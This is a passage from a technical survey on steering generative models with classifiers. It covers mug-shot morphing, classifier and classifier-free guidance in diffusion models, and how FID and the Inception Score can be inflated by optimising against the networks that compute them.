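In a footnote, Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge the problem of adversarial examples but add that these are "quite rare in nature" and usually occur only when someone creates them on purpose.

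This is reasonable for real mug shots, but it does not apply to the morphs. Morphing follows the predictor's gradient to change its output, which is also how people commonly make adversarial examples. The researchers did not intend to fool the network, but the calculation is the same. A search aimed at such images can find them easily even if they are extremely rare among random images. The researchers' precautions with the noise layers show that the search could produce unrealistic faces without them.

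An image can look realistic and still be misclassified. The quality of the morphs is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right.

On real photographs, each additional point of grooming lowers the predicted risk by about 1.7 percentage points. Grooming can change by at most eight points on its scale, so a rough calculation attributes only about 14 of the 28 percentage points between 13% and 41% to the largest possible change. The true contribution could be larger, because noisy ratings make the relationship look weaker than it is and the relationship may not be linear. The rest could come from a fuller face and other visible changes, or partly from patterns that affect only this network.

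This doubt does not apply to the two named features, because they were also checked on real mug shots, which nobody had altered. That check does not show why any particular morph's score changed, but a held-out predictor could help explain it. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried two smaller networks before choosing their final one, and scoring the same morphs with those would show how much of the 28-point difference carried over.

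### When the judge is wrong

Even a perfect predictor of judges would reproduce their errors. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether judges might be using the face as a reasonable guide to risk. In their data, detention rises by 0.61 percentage points for each point of predicted rearrest risk, and by 0.70 for each point of the mug-shot prediction. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, then each point of the mug-shot prediction should come with

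$$\frac{0.70}{0.61} \approx 1.14$$

points of additional rearrest. Among released defendants, the actual figure was 0.61.

Nobody knows how often the detained defendants would have been arrested again. To close the gap, the relationship among detained defendants would have to be 2.88, nearly five times as strong as among released defendants. The researchers consider this implausible. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because police may react to the same faces as judges do. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network has learned errors in judges' decisions.

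That is useful for this study, which aimed to find out what influences judges, but it would be harmful if someone used the same network to assess defendants. A morph with a 13% predicted risk of jail shows a face that judges would probably treat leniently, not a person who is less dangerous. The check on real photographs cannot reveal this difference because it compares the features with the same judges' decisions.

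### Extensions to other data

Dell and Rambachan describe a 2026 study by Obermeyer and colleagues that applies the same approach to electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The study uses a predictor of sudden cardiac death to steer a generator of these recordings, and people then describe what changes. According to the slides, this led to a new marker of the condition. The predictor is less likely to learn human prejudice from its labels because sudden death, unlike a judge's decision, is not a matter of opinion.

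Language models could replace the people who name the features, but they can propose far more candidates, which makes false discoveries more likely. In one system that Dell and Rambachan cite, only 13 of 3,296 candidate hypotheses survived a correction for the number of tests. Dell and Rambachan warn that the hypothesis with the best result on the test data will usually look stronger than it is, because researchers picked it for that result. The problem is smaller for Ludwig and Mullainathan because they had only two new features to test and had held back a large set of cases.

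The method does not yet work for text. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example in which researchers steered a language model with a trained predictor of an outcome to generate hypotheses, and they list changing data to move a predictor's score while keeping the data realistic as an open problem. A study of child protection cases in Michigan therefore compared real case notes. It grouped cases whose administrative records indicated similar risk, then had a language model compare the notes with the highest and lowest predicted chance that an investigator would open a case. Five themes from these comparisons captured about 84% of the predictive signal in the notes. Because every note is real, the predictor never has to score an artificial one. But two real notes, like two real faces, also differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction.

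## Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Classifier guidance uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model while it is still turning noise into an image. Unlike most of the classifiers described so far, which score finished images, this one has to score images that are partly or almost entirely noise. The method helped diffusion models overtake GANs in 2021, but it raised suspicion that some of the gain came from fooling the networks that measure image quality.

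### The guided sampling step

To train a diffusion model, engineers add a random amount of noise to a photograph and have a network predict that noise from the result. Sampling starts from pure noise, $x_T$. At each step, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution. The network's noise estimate $\epsilon(x_t)$ determines the mean $\mu$ of this distribution, while the variance $\Sigma$ is either fixed or learned as a separate output of the network. After a few hundred steps, the sampler produces the finished image, $x_0$.

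The noise estimate also gives the model's score, the direction towards likelier images:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise in $x_t$. To draw an image with label $y$, the sampler needs the score of $p(x_t \mid y)$ instead. As shown earlier, Bayes' rule makes this the sum of the model's score and the classifier's gradient, because the remaining factor, $p(y)$, does not depend on the image. With a weight $s$ on the classifier's term, the guided score is

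$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) apply this to one sampling step. Over such a short distance, $\log p(y \mid x_t)$ is close to a straight line with slope $g$. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a shifted mean. The sampler therefore draws $x_{t-1}$ around $\mu + s\Sigma g$ instead of $\mu$.

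Under Bayes' rule, the weight is 1. A larger weight $s$ has the same effect as replacing $p(y \mid x_t)$ with $p(y \mid x_t)^s$, which magnifies the ratio between the probabilities the classifier assigns to different images. If it assigns 0.9 to one image and 0.6 to another, the ratio is 1.5 at a weight of 1 and about 58 at a weight of 10.

### Variety against class accuracy

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on two diffusion models trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, one without labels and one that took the label as an input. In the table, as before, precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall measures variety.

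| Model | Weight | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

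For the model with labels, a higher guidance weight steadily improved precision and the Inception Score but reduced recall. FID depends on both quality and variety, so it was best at an intermediate weight. The diffusion model had a better FID than the best GAN, BigGAN-deep, only with guidance. At 512 by 512, guidance lowered the diffusion model's FID from 23.24 to 7.72, compared with 8.43 for BigGAN-deep. At 256 by 256, BigGAN-deep had an FID of 6.95 and a recall of 0.28, while the guided model had a recall of 0.52.

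The model without labels did worse at a weight of 1 than with no guidance. The classifier gave its finished images a probability of about 50% for the requested class, but they did not look like that class. With an exact model and an exact classifier, a weight of 1 would have produced the right images, so at least one of the two was wrong. Raising the weight to 10 brought the probability close to 100%, and the images requested as corgis now looked like corgis. Dhariwal and Nichol conclude that the weight can grow tenfold without producing adversarial examples. The score and the visible quality rose together in this case, but the score alone was a poor measure of quality, since images that scored about 50% did not resemble the requested class.

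The loss of variety does not require any classifier error. In the earlier example with three images, half of class 1 is $b$, an image it shares with class 2, and an exact classifier gives $b$ a probability of 1/2. Sampling in proportion to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$ gives these shares:

| Weight s | Share of b in class 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

At a weight of 1 the share of $b$ is exactly right, whereas the auxiliary classifier GAN lost some of $b$ at any positive weight. The share is right only if the diffusion model does not also take the label as an input. A model that does so already draws $b$ half the time without guidance, so guiding it with a weight of 1 is equivalent to a total weight of 2.

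### Why the classifier trains on noisy images

Early in sampling, $x_t$ is almost pure noise, which is off-distribution for a classifier trained on clean photographs. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on pictures of four kinds of sports ball. A classifier trained on clean pictures was right on 99.2% of clean test pictures but only 26.65% of noisy ones, barely better than guessing. One trained on noisy pictures reached 64.1% on noisy pictures and still exceeded 99% on clean ones. Much higher accuracy on the noisy pictures was unlikely, because the noisiest third had no visible structure.

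The correct label probabilities also depend on the amount of noise. For pure noise, each label's probability should equal how common that label is, and the gradient should be zero. A guidance classifier therefore usually takes the noise level as an input. Dhariwal and Nichol built theirs from half of the diffusion model's architecture and trained it on the same noise as the diffusion model.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how training on noisy images can also correct a classifier's gradient. In that example, $u$ was zero in every real image, so a classifier with log-odds of $2x + 10u$ was right 84% of the time, as often as one that ignored $u$. Now add normal noise with variance 1 to both numbers. The classifier that ignores $u$ is right 76% of the time, but the one that uses $u$ is right only 58% of the time, because $u$ now varies at random and outweighs $x$. Training on noisy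 examples would push the coefficient of $u$ towards zero. It would also halve the coefficient of $x$, since the correct log-odds at this noise level are $x$ instead of $2x$.

### Accurate classifiers with wrong gradients

Training a classifier on noisy images does not guarantee good gradients, even if it leads to high accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give two arguments about accuracy and gradients in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, but only one applies to guidance.

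Their main argument starts from the fact, noted earlier, that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That number can be an arbitrary function of the image, so the gradient of each logit can change arbitrarily while every probability stays the same. This is a serious problem for methods that explain a classifier through its logits. It doesn't affect guidance, which uses the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$, where the added function cancels out.

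The argument in Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix does apply. Adding a ripple, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the classifier's loss changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, but can change its slope by as much as $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss barely changes, while the slope can be off by 10. They add that when a classifier is nearly certain, its loss gradient is close to zero, so even small errors can dominate it.

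*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* uses the ripple to prove that, for almost any data in which the classes overlap, a classifier's predicted probabilities can get ever closer to the truth while its guidance gradients get worse. In a simulation with 50-dimensional data, making the ripple finer and lower reduced the classifier's error, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, from about 0.02 to 0.002, but raised the mean squared error of its gradient from about 4 to about 300.

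The same paper proves that smoothness prevents this. If the classifier's slope and curvature stay within limits that the true probabilities also satisfy, a small divergence guarantees a small gradient error. But the guarantee is weak. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the bound on the squared gradient error only about tenfold, and the paper gives an example in which the error shrinks that slowly. It also notes that some of the conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. It recommends choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

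Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments suggest how large the effect can be. They trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, generated images by following each version's gradients from random starting points, and used a separately trained classifier to evaluate the images. One of the training methods, score matching, makes the logits describe more accurately which images are likely, while its reverse makes them less accurate.

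| Training method | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images that the separate classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The last network was more accurate on photographs than the one above it but far worse at generating recognisable images. The evidence is indirect, because these searches followed logits instead of log-probabilities and had no diffusion model to keep the images realistic.

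### Guidance as an attack on the metrics

Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that a guided sampler, like an adversarial attack, repeatedly follows a classifier's gradient to raise the score of a label. FID and the Inception Score are both computed using an image classifier, so guided images might score well partly because they contain patterns that fool classifiers, without looking any better.

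The guidance classifier is not the Inception network used to compute the metrics, so the patterns would have to transfer from one network to the other for this to happen. The worry is reasonable, because the evolved fooling images transferred between two different networks about one time in five. However, a diffusion model limits such patterns much more than those searches did.

Ho and Salimans tested whether guidance could produce the same gains without a classifier. Their method uses Bayes' rule in reverse. Since $p(y \mid x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t \mid y)/p(x_t)$, the gradient of its logarithm is the difference between two scores, one with the label and one without. In classifier-free guidance, as described earlier, a single diffusion model learns to estimate both. At each step, the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

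$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

With $w = 0$, this is an ordinary model that takes a label. A larger $w$ moves the image further in the direction that the label shifts the estimate. Omitting the label from 10% or 20% of training examples worked about equally well, but omitting it from half was worse.

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, the results followed the same pattern as classifier guidance:

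| Weight w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The best FID was 2.43, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier. But each step runs the diffusion model twice, so using half as many steps makes for a fairer comparison of computing time. The best FID was then 3.02.

The experiment shows that a sampler can reach such scores without following the gradient of a separate classifier, so gains of this size need not come from an attack on classifiers. The earlier gains may still have come partly from such an attack, because two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons. To find out, researchers would have to compare guided and unguided images using human raters or a network unrelated to both the guidance and the metrics.

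Ho and Salimans also argue that their sampler cannot be attacking a classifier, because the difference between two imperfect network estimates is generally not the gradient of any classifier. That holds only for imperfect estimates, since the difference between exact ones would be the gradient of a perfect classifier. A better reason to trust the method is that both estimates come from a network that learned to remove noise from real images, so it had to learn what images look like and not only what separates the classes.

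Guidance without a classifier still reduces variety. Its target is a sharpened version of the class, so image $b$ in the three-image example disappears as before. Strong guidance also gave the images saturated colours. Ho and Salimans warn that the loss of variety could be harmful in applications where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

### Training the classifier against small perturbations

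Another approach is to keep the classifier and improve its gradients. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Other researchers had found that the gradients of such classifiers tend to highlight features that people associate with the class, while the gradients of ordinary classifiers look like noise.

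For each training photograph, Kawar and colleagues added a random amount of diffusion noise, then changed the noisy image in up to seven small steps to make the classifier mislabel it. They stopped as soon as the classifier failed, then trained it on the altered image with the correct label. Stopping early mattered because a full attack on an already noisy image could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

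They motivate this with Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about adding a function to all the logits, but adding one does not affect guidance. Adversarial training does not strictly rule out the ripple either, because a ripple of height 0.001 can raise the loss by only 0.001 wherever the attack moves the image. The support for the method therefore comes from its results.

With Dhariwal and Nichol's labelled diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the new classifier lowered the best FID from 2.97 to 2.85. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Recall fell because the new classifier reached its best FID at a weight of 1 and the ordinary one at 0.5. When both used a weight of 1, the new classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53).

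An improvement of 0.12 in FID is small, and the reliability of FID is itself in question. Kawar and colleagues therefore also showed people 200 pairs of images, one from each classifier, made with the same label and random numbers. They asked which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the new classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest indicated no difference. Excluding the "no difference" answers, a majority preferred the new classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary one's in 31.5%.

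Because people made these judgements, the preference is hard to attribute to patterns that fool a network but not people. The preference suggests that the ordinary classifier's gradients had been limiting image quality. The survey did not include unguided images, so it cannot show how much of the original gain from guidance people could see.

### Stabilising the gradients of ordinary classifiers

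Training a classifier on noisy images for every diffusion model is inconvenient, and sometimes the only classifier available was not trained on them. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues tried to make such classifiers usable for guidance. They call their noise-trained classifier "robust", but they did not give it the kind of adversarial training that Kawar and colleagues used.

They used each classifier to guide a diffusion model towards baseballs and compared the direction of its gradient from one step to the next. The noise-trained classifier's gradient kept a fairly constant direction. Successive gradients from the clean-trained classifier were almost at right angles, as random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be.

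The paper tests two remedies. One is to estimate the finished image from the current noisy one and give that estimate to the classifier:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The gradient then has to pass back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier, which takes much more memory and time. The other remedy is Adam, a standard optimisation method that averages gradients over past steps and rescales them.

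| Treatment of the gradient | Noise-trained classifier: accuracy | FID | Clean-trained classifier: accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 26.6 | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Estimate of the finished image | 81.3% | 38.1 | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Adam | 92.2% | 26.6 | 15.6% | 127.5 |
| Both | 78.1% | 34.5 | 85.9% | 24.3 |

Without either remedy, the noise-trained classifier was ahead by 81 percentage points in accuracy and 100 points in FID. Using both remedies closed most of the accuracy gap and all of the FID gap. Adam alone did not help, because the average of meaningless directions is also meaningless. Using both remedies on the noise-trained classifier made its results worse, which Vaeth and colleagues attribute to oversmoothing gradients that were already good.

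These numbers come from 64 images per setting, which is very few for FID. The accuracy was also measured with the same classifier that guided the images, so the 85.9% could partly come from images that exploit the classifier's errors. The 15.6% reflects a different failure, in which the classifier's gradients were so erratic that following them did not raise even its own score.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, extended the work to photographs of faces, using 50,176 images per setting in most tests. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the accuracy of the classifier trained on clean images fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the noising process. Guidance with its raw gradients pushed the sampler so far off course that it produced no usable images.

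The best treatment combined the estimate of the finished image with a moving average, in which each new gradient counts for 1% and the previous average for 99%. The average starts at zero, so a constant gradient would reach about 10% of its full strength after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. This helps because the earliest gradients, computed from almost pure noise, are the least reliable.

| Images | Result with the stabilised clean-trained classifier |
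|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 by 64 pixels, towards "female" | FID of 13.9 against real images of the class, better than with the noise-trained classifier |
| Three kinds of sports ball, 64 by 64 pixels, towards "baseball" | FID against real baseballs down from 155.2 to 18.5; accuracy up from 29.6% to 91.1% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256 by 256 pixels, towards "female" | Accuracy above 99%; FID against real images of the class down by 7.5 |

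For the larger faces, the researchers used a diffusion model that others had trained, which shows that the treatment can work with an existing model, but the test used only 1,024 images. The study covered one classifier design and one sampling method. The best weight ranged from 10 to 150 depending on the data, so a new application would need its own tuning. The researchers again used the guiding classifier to measure its own accuracy.

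A moving average can cancel only errors that change from step to step. If a classifier has learned that long hair means "female", its gradient will point towards longer hair at every step, and averaging will preserve that direction. In the CelebA-HQ samples, male faces changed slightly towards whatever features the classifier associated with "female". Neither the accuracy nor the FID shows whether those features define the label or just often occur with it.

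### What current image models use

Classifier-free guidance is widely used in large image models, where a text description generally replaces the label. It is popular partly because it is simple. Ho and Salimans needed to change only one line of code in training and one in sampling, and they didn't have to train a second network.

Classifier guidance is still used. Lu (2026) covers both methods in a textbook on generative models, and *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) describes the classifier version as widely used. Its main advantage is that a user can add a new condition to a finished diffusion model by training only a classifier. Kawar and colleagues note that it can also combine several labels in one image by adding their gradients. Vaeth and colleagues list explaining classifiers and designing proteins and molecules among its uses.

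## When the network that steers also grades the images

Researchers usually judge an image generator by its Inception Score or its FID. Both scores are computed with Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If Inception or a similar network also helped steer the generator, a better score may mean only that the steering worked. Ho and Salimans raised this worry about guided diffusion models. Several researchers have measured how large the effect can be by deliberately improving the scores without improving the images.

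### How the two scores work

Inception gives an image $x$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each of 1,000 labels. With $p(y)$ as the average of these probabilities over all the generated images, the Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the logarithm of the score equals $H(y) - H(y \mid x)$. The first entropy is high when the images cover many labels evenly, and the second is low when Inception is confident about each image. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000, and its formula doesn't use any real images.

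Steering with a classifier raises the Inception Score almost by definition. Suppose a generator draws all 1,000 labels equally often, and Inception gives the requested label a probability $q$ and splits the rest evenly among the other labels. The score is then 32 for $q = 0.6$, 362 for $q = 0.9$ and 882 for $q = 0.99$, whatever the images look like. The higher score that StyleGAN-XL gained from its classifier term was therefore weak evidence of better images, especially since its FID hardly changed.

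Even an exact classifier would not fix the score. In the earlier example with two classes centred on −1 and +1, real data scores about 1.40. A generator that produces only −10 and +10 scores 2.00, the highest possible with two classes, though real data almost never contains such values.

FID does use real images. It takes 2,048 features from the layer just before Inception's label scores and compares their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together) in real images, $r$, and generated ones, $g$:

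$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

$\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. FID can be zero even if the distributions differ. For example, a feature might be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images but take only the values −1 and +1, equally often, in generated ones.

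Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that only one linear step separates these features from the label scores, so the features correspond closely to ImageNet's labels. FID also depends on which copy of Inception is used and how many images are measured. The same face generator had an FID of 5.30 with the standard copy and 3.69 with another. With 5,000 images instead of 50,000, the standard copy gave 11.65.

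### Optimising the Inception Score directly

Barratt and Sharma wrote a "generator" that works through the 1,000 labels in turn. For each label, it starts from random pixels and takes a hundred small steps along the gradient of Inception's probability for that label. The resulting images were lightly altered noise, yet they had an Inception Score of 986. When it started from the output of a GAN trained on small photographs, the score was about 900, though the images looked no more natural than before. The best published scores at the time were around 10.

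These searches used Inception's gradient, but a research team can also optimise the score without it. Barratt and Sharma warn that using the score to choose a model's settings, or to decide when to stop training, tends to favour models that exploit it. The field as a whole also optimises the score slightly by promoting high-scoring models, but Barratt and Sharma expect this to matter only if it continues for a long time.

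The score also varies between networks that classify about equally well. Three versions of Inception, with accuracies between 75.6% and 77.7% on ImageNet, gave the same set of small photographs scores of 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9. Differences of this size could change which of two generators scores higher.

### Lowering FID without changing an image

ImageNet has no label for a face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most. These were usually outside the face, where Inception detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties. A generator could therefore improve its FID by producing these objects in the right proportions, even if its faces got no better.

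To test how far this could go, they generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2 and gave each a weight. They adjusted the weights to lower FID, then used them as probabilities to draw 50,000 images from the collection. Only the selection changed. They then computed the same kind of distance using other networks' features.

| Network supplying the features | Fall in distance, faces | Fall in distance, places |
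|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained on ImageNet labels | 66% | 72% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 37% | 38% |
| SwAV, trained without labels | 13% | 17% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 4% | 11% |

For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, normally a major advance, but the images with the highest and lowest weights contained visible flaws in roughly equal proportions. The small falls with CLIP could reflect a slight real improvement. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same Inception features with a different formula, fell by 88% for faces, so changing the formula alone does not solve the problem.

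The ResNet-50 figures show why the choice of a second network matters. A researcher who had checked the result only with ResNet-50 would have seen a fall of more than a third and probably concluded that the images were better.

The same problem can arise by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses the features of a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with a StyleGAN2 model that had about the same FID and recall on faces. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and its CLIP-based distance was much worse. Human raters in an earlier study had also judged its faces lower in quality. The likely reason is that the discriminator trained the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-related details that affect FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues urge similar care with Kumari and colleagues' method, which also uses pretrained networks in its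 discriminator.

They do not recommend abandoning FID. It reliably shows when training has failed, and when a small change to one system improves its FID, the images are usually better too. FID is less trustworthy for comparing very different systems, especially if only one of them used ImageNet features. For those comparisons, they recommend checking the result with a network that did not learn from ImageNet labels.

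### A three-way test in molecule design

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested the idea of a held-out classifier in drug research, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. There, a generator proposes molecules, and a classifier steers it by predicting whether each will act on a chosen protein.

Renz and colleagues split the known molecules into two random halves with the same proportion of active ones. They then trained three random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. A forest's score is the share of its trees that predict "active".

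| Classifier | Training data | Possible reason for a score below the steering classifier's |
|---|---|---|
| Steering classifier | First half | |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | The generator exploited accidents of one model's training |
| Data control | Second half | The generator exploited accidents in one sample of molecules |

Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of generator on three proteins. The steering score rose, but both control scores ended lower than the steering score on average and sometimes fell during the search. They concluded that the generators were exploiting errors specific to the steering classifier or its data, and suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

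Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) objected in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the three classifiers might already disagree about ordinary molecules. They repeated the experiment, but first set aside a tenth of the molecules and added close variants to that set. No generator had optimised these molecules, yet the steering classifier and the data control differed by about 0.3 on the ones with the highest steering scores. For one protein, EGFR, the highest steering scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the data control gave the same molecules less than 0.2.

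This gap can arise from selection alone. The molecules that one classifier scores highest include many that it overrates, and a second classifier will probably rate those lower. A better measure of exploitation compares real and generated molecules with the same steering score $s$:

$$\text{excess gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{control}} \mid s, \text{real}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{control}} \mid s, \text{generated}\big]$$

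Suppose a generated molecule has a steering score of 0.55 and a control score of 0.2. The raw gap is 0.35, but if real molecules with the same steering score also have control scores of about 0.2, the excess gap is about zero. Langevin and colleagues estimated the range of control scores to expect from real molecules, and the generated molecules did not fall below it. Exploitation therefore isn't needed to explain the original result, though they acknowledge that it may still have occurred. For EGFR, the real molecules also provide no direct comparison for generated molecules with steering scores above 0.6.

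Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed on real molecules from the start. In one, they used larger forests with less detailed trees. In the other, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. They also started the generators from the molecules they had set aside. The large gap disappeared in both tasks.

The gap on the paired task can be small even if the generator exploits the steering classifier's errors, because the data control can learn the same errors when each half of the data contains near copies of the molecules in the other. Many of the generated molecules were unsuitable as drugs, with features such as long chains of sulphur atoms, even when all three classifiers scored them highly.

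For images, researchers can measure an equivalent of the excess gap by running the held-out classifier on real photographs as well as generated images, as the Plug and Play experiment did with Inception.

### Shared errors

A held-out classifier is most useful when it disagrees with the steering classifier, because disagreement shows that at least one score is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since both classifiers may have made the same mistake.

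Suppose each of two classifiers wrongly accepts a share $e$ of bad images, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If the first has accepted a bad image, the second also accepts it with probability

$$e + \rho(1 - e)$$

With $e = 0.1$ and independent errors, the second classifier accepts 10% of the first one's mistakes. With $\rho = 0.28$, it accepts 35%. The calculation assumes that nobody has searched for images that fool the first classifier. Such a search could raise or lower the share, depending on which errors it finds.

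The 0.28 figure comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studied simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to judge whether a statement is true. Using models from different families instead of one changed the rate of shared false answers by less than one percentage point.

Other studies of language models found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could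 not identify which one.

These rates may not carry over to images, but image classifiers have similar reasons to share errors. They often learn from the same photographs, with the same labels and accidental associations, which may explain why some fooling images transferred between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. In the FID experiment, ResNet-50's results followed Inception's much more closely than CLIP's did. Differences in training task and data therefore seem to matter more than differences in design, but CLIP also learned from photographs and can share associations common in them.

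### Training on FID and its successors

Until recently, researchers mostly improved FID indirectly, because a reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, too many to use in every training step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) get around this by keeping running averages of the features' mean and covariance over many batches, while computing the gradient only through the current batch of 1,024 images.

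Training existing generators further with this loss lowered FID on ImageNet to 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the same training set. The generated images therefore score better than the real photographs, though people can still easily tell the two apart.

Yang and colleagues also trained on the equivalent distance in newer networks. To make the results comparable, they divided each distance by the distance for real validation photographs, so those photographs score 1. They did not use CLIP in the training shown here.

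| Network used in training | Inception ratio | DINOv2 ratio | SigLIP2 ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

Generators can therefore be optimised for the newer measures too, and those measures then overstate the improvement. Training on DINOv2 cut the ratio measured with DINOv2 by 79%, but the ratio measured with CLIP by only 32%. Still, the CLIP ratio was held out of training and it did fall, and the images had better-formed objects than those from the generator trained on Inception, even though their FID was worse.

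In a stress test with a learning rate 100 times higher, a generator reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, whereas real validation photographs have an Inception Score of 232. But the generator's images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws. Its average ratio over six networks rose from 13.70 before this training to 50.66 after it.

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the weakness by freezing a generator and learning one pattern of noise to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a separate training run on Inception's features, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the held-out CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

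Training on several frozen networks helps, but scores improve less on networks left out of training. For one generator that Gao and colleagues tested, training on three networks reduced the average ratio for those networks from 16.2 to 2.6, and the average for three held-out networks from 15.1 to 8.5. Gao and colleagues then added another copy of Inception and kept updating it to separate real images from generated ones, much like a GAN's discriminator. This lowered the held-out average to 6.0. Adding the same network without updating it made the results worse, which supports their view that the problem is the frozen features and not Inception's design. Adding an ordinary discriminator instead improved FID but raised the held-out average to 8.9.

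### Current metrics and human judgement

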